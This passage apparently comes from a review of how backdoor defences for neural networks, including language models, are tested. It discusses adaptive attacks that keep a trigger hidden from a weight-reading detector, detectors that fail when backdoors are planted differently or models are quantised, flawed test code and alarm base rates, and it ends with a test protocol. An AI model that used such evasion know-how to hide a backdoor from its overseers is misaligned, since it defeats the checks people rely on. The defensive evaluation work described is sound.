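A defence is practical only if it runs within the time and memory available. Three defences failed to finish within ten hours in some tests, and some ImageNet runs crashed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A defence that takes a minute on CIFAR-10 may be unusable for a company with a hundred times as much data.

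A single run also isn't enough to judge a defence. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times with each defence. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them, so a good result from a single run may be luck.

Unlike the measurements above, an adaptive attack tests a defence against someone who knows about it. Ordinary attacks only show how the defence performs against someone who doesn't. Most defences are published, about 80% of them with code, so a serious attacker can read the paper and practise against the defence.

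*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports both kinds of test. Its detector compares a fine-tuned language model with its base model and measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then ranks the tokens by how high their scores are relative to those in a few clean fine-tunes. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. One of several attacks designed to defeat the detector kept the trigger out of first place in all eight models tested, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy did not change.

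The second result makes the paper more useful to a defender because it shows that the detector can catch careless attackers but not informed ones. Failed adaptive attacks would have been weaker evidence, because someone else might design a better attack. The strength of an adaptive test depends on who ran it, what they knew and how long they spent.

### Detectors that depend on how the backdoor was planted

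Benchmarks for detectors usually contain backdoors planted in a standard way. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on backdoors planted in different ways. Two of the detectors reconstruct triggers, and the third classifies whole models from statistics of their weights. On 140 models from an earlier TrojAI round, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

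Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in a small language model that classified sentiment or detected hate speech. They used three kinds of trigger and varied how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned examples. Both stronger and weaker training than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 settings. In one case, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

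The classifier's training set contained models trained in the usual way, and the weights of models trained differently fell outside the range in that set. Yan and colleagues suggest adding more varied models to the set but didn't test this. Even at the usual training intensity, one of the trigger-reconstruction detectors found almost none of the backdoors in the sentiment models, though it had caught 81% on the TrojAI benchmark. The study covers only one small classifier, so it doesn't show how well detectors would work on chatbots.

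*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) reports that four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, tended to miss image-classifier backdoors that worked on only a small share of triggered inputs.

A detector can also flag clean models because of how they were trained. An early version of the weight-reading method from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes eliminated these false alarms. A supplier who tests a detector only on clean models from its own training pipeline would miss this problem.

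Whether a defence works also depends on the type of trigger. Microsoft's language-model scanner needs the model to leak its poisoned examples, but when Haselhorst and colleagues had their model with the Harry Potter backdoor write 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

### Measuring stealth in three places

Researchers often call an attack stealthy because people can't see the trigger. In October 2026, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks on image classifiers leave in three places:

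- in the inputs, how much the trigger changes the image;
- in the features, how far triggered images form a separate group in the network's representation;
- in the weights, how far the backdoor depends on a few unusual channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern.

One comparison covered 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate on one type of network. No attack left the smallest traces in all three places examined. For example, WaNet's warps barely change the image, but the triggered images can still stand out inside the network.

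Tajalli and colleagues calculated rank correlations to see whether one measure could replace another. A value of 1 means two measures rank the attacks in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

| | Inputs | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Features | | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Weights | | | 0.50 |

Measures of how visible an attack is in the same place agree fairly well, but a small change to the image gives almost no indication of how visible the attack is in the features. The negative correlation between the input and weight measures suggests that attacks that are harder to see in the image tend to leave slightly larger traces in the weights. This is encouraging for a defender who uses several kinds of check, because an attack that passes one may fail another.

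The review by Abad and colleagues describes one attack, Grond, as stealthy in all three places. Tajalli and two colleagues worked on both the review and the newer paper, whose measurements don't support that description. Grond was the most balanced of the ten attacks, but in its worst category it ranked around the 42nd percentile, where lower means smaller traces.

A backdoor that doesn't work can also look stealthy, since the network processes triggered images much like any others. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the 15 combinations whose attack success rate was below 60%, and again without the 25 below 80%. The same attacks were the stealthiest in each place, though the 80% cutoff left only one successful example for two of them. The measurements can help a researcher choose a varied set of test attacks. But they require the trigger and often a clean network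 for comparison, so a user can't use them to check whether a downloaded model is safe.

### Testing the version that people will use

Researchers usually test defences on full-precision models, but many companies deploy quantised ones. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted a BadNets backdoor in two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs, and tested five defences on each at three levels of precision.

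| Precision | Detections out of 10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full (32-bit) | 2 | 99.8% and 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.8% and 99.4% |
| 4-bit | 1 | 91.0% and 99.3% |

The abstract correctly reports that every defence had a detection rate of zero after 8-bit quantisation, but four of the five had detected nothing at full precision either. Two of those four, spectral signatures and Fine-Pruning, were designed to filter data and repair networks respectively, not to judge whole models. The only change was that Neural Cleanse missed two models it had caught at full precision.

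Neural Cleanse looks for a class that an unusually small patch can trigger. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the patch for the target class had a size of 216, compared with a median of 282. On the 8-bit network, the patches for all ten classes had the same size, 27.9, so Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights makes it hard for the search to find different patches for different classes.

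A simpler explanation is that the search did not run properly. It needs gradients, which show how each change to the patch affects the output, but current tools don't directly support computing them for quantised models, according to *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), two of four detectors failed on 8-bit models even though the trigger was deliberately easy to find, but Neural Cleanse was not one of those two. The newer result may therefore be due more to the software than to the method.

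A clean scan of an 8-bit model is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Pandey and Ye advise scanning the full-precision model before quantising it, and also testing the exact version that will be deployed. Both are necessary because some backdoors become active only when the model is quantised.

### Errors in the test code

A careful test design doesn't help if the code is wrong. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the official code for attacks on federated learning and found that most of the attacks added the trigger after the software had preprocessed the image. A real attacker can change only the original image, so these tests gave the attacker an ability that real attackers don't have.

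The A3FL attack allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and it became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for 3DFed implemented a defence incorrectly, which made the defence much worse at spotting malicious updates. Neurotoxin used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so its reported success rate could partly reflect memorisation.

According to the abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, such bugs inflated the reported results of several attacks. In the standardised tests of *BackFed*, several popular methods performed worse than their designers had claimed. Inflated attack results can lead a defender to reject a useful defence. A bug that weakens the test attack is more dangerous because it makes a poor defence look good. An assessor can catch the most obvious cases by checking that each attack works when the defence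 is switched off.

### What an alarm means

Even correct test results are easy to misread when backdoors are rare. The detector that Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft built for hand-edited checkpoints caught 91.4% of the edited ones in their test and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. Suppose a repository scans 100,000 checkpoints, one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the detector performs at the same rates. It would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored checkpoints and about 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would have a backdoor.

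- Of the 100 backdoored checkpoints, it flags about 91.
- Of the 99,900 clean checkpoints, it flags about 9,690.

Only 91 of roughly 9,780 alarms are real, or 0.93%. In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

share of alarms that are real = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f).

The false-positive rate matters most here. Even if it were 2%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, only about 4% of alarms would be real.

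The same detector is far more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. If an intruder had access to a company's model store and one checkpoint in ten may have a backdoor, about 51% of the alarms would be real. Passing the scan also makes a checkpoint somewhat less suspicious. In the repository example, the chance of a backdoor falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500, provided that any backdoor resembles those in the test.

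A test with no false positives can be misleading too. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran Microsoft's language-model scanner on 13 clean models and flagged none. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of that result is

(1 − r)¹³.

This equals 5% when r is 20.6%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags up to about 21% of clean models.

Those two possibilities would have very different consequences in practice. The scanner caught 87.8% of the models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence. If one model in 1,000 has such a backdoor, every alarm is real when the scanner never flags a clean model, but only about 0.4% of alarms are real when it flags 21% of clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to tell which case applies. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a tester would need to scan 299 clean models without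 a false alarm. For at least half the alarms to be real when one model in 1,000 has the backdoor, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%, and showing that would take more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

### A test protocol

Nobody can test every combination of attack, model and setting. The completed runs in Abad and colleagues' study took more than 170 days of computing time, even without the two scanners they tested separately. An assessor can still require a smaller set of tests that covers the main ways a result can mislead:

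1. The supplier states which attackers and types of model the defence is for and what access it needs. It fixes all settings and pass marks before the test begins.
2. The testers use models and data like those in the intended application, with at least two different architectures. Good results on CIFAR-10 do not count as evidence for a system that handles large photographs or text.
3. The attacks include old and recent ones, with both wrong and correct labels. Between them, they should be hard to see in the inputs, in the features and in the weights. The testers vary the poison rate, the training intensity and the strength of the backdoor, and confirm that each backdoor works as intended without the defence.
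4. The testers also run the defence on clean models, including some with different training recipes. A supplier who claims a false-positive rate below 1% needs at least 299 clean models with no false alarm, or a larger number if there are any.
5. For every attack, the report gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy before and after the defence, with the loss in the worst class. It also gives running time and memory use, and the spread over repeated runs. Ten runs were enough to expose large variation in Abad and colleagues' test.
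6. People who did not design the defence try to break it with full knowledge of how it works. The report says how much time and computing power they had, and whether their attacks lost effectiveness or clean accuracy in getting past it.
7. The testers repeat the main tests on the exact version that will go into use, after any fine-tuning, merging or quantisation. If a scanner can't run properly on that version, the report says so and does not record a pass.
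8. An outside team reruns part of the test from the released code. It checks that triggers go into the original inputs, that test data are separate from training data, and that any rival defence in the comparison received the same amount of tuning.
9. For a detector, the supplier estimates how many alarms a year the user should expect and how many of them will be real, using the upper end of the confidence interval for false positives. The user then decides whether it has enough staff to investigate them.
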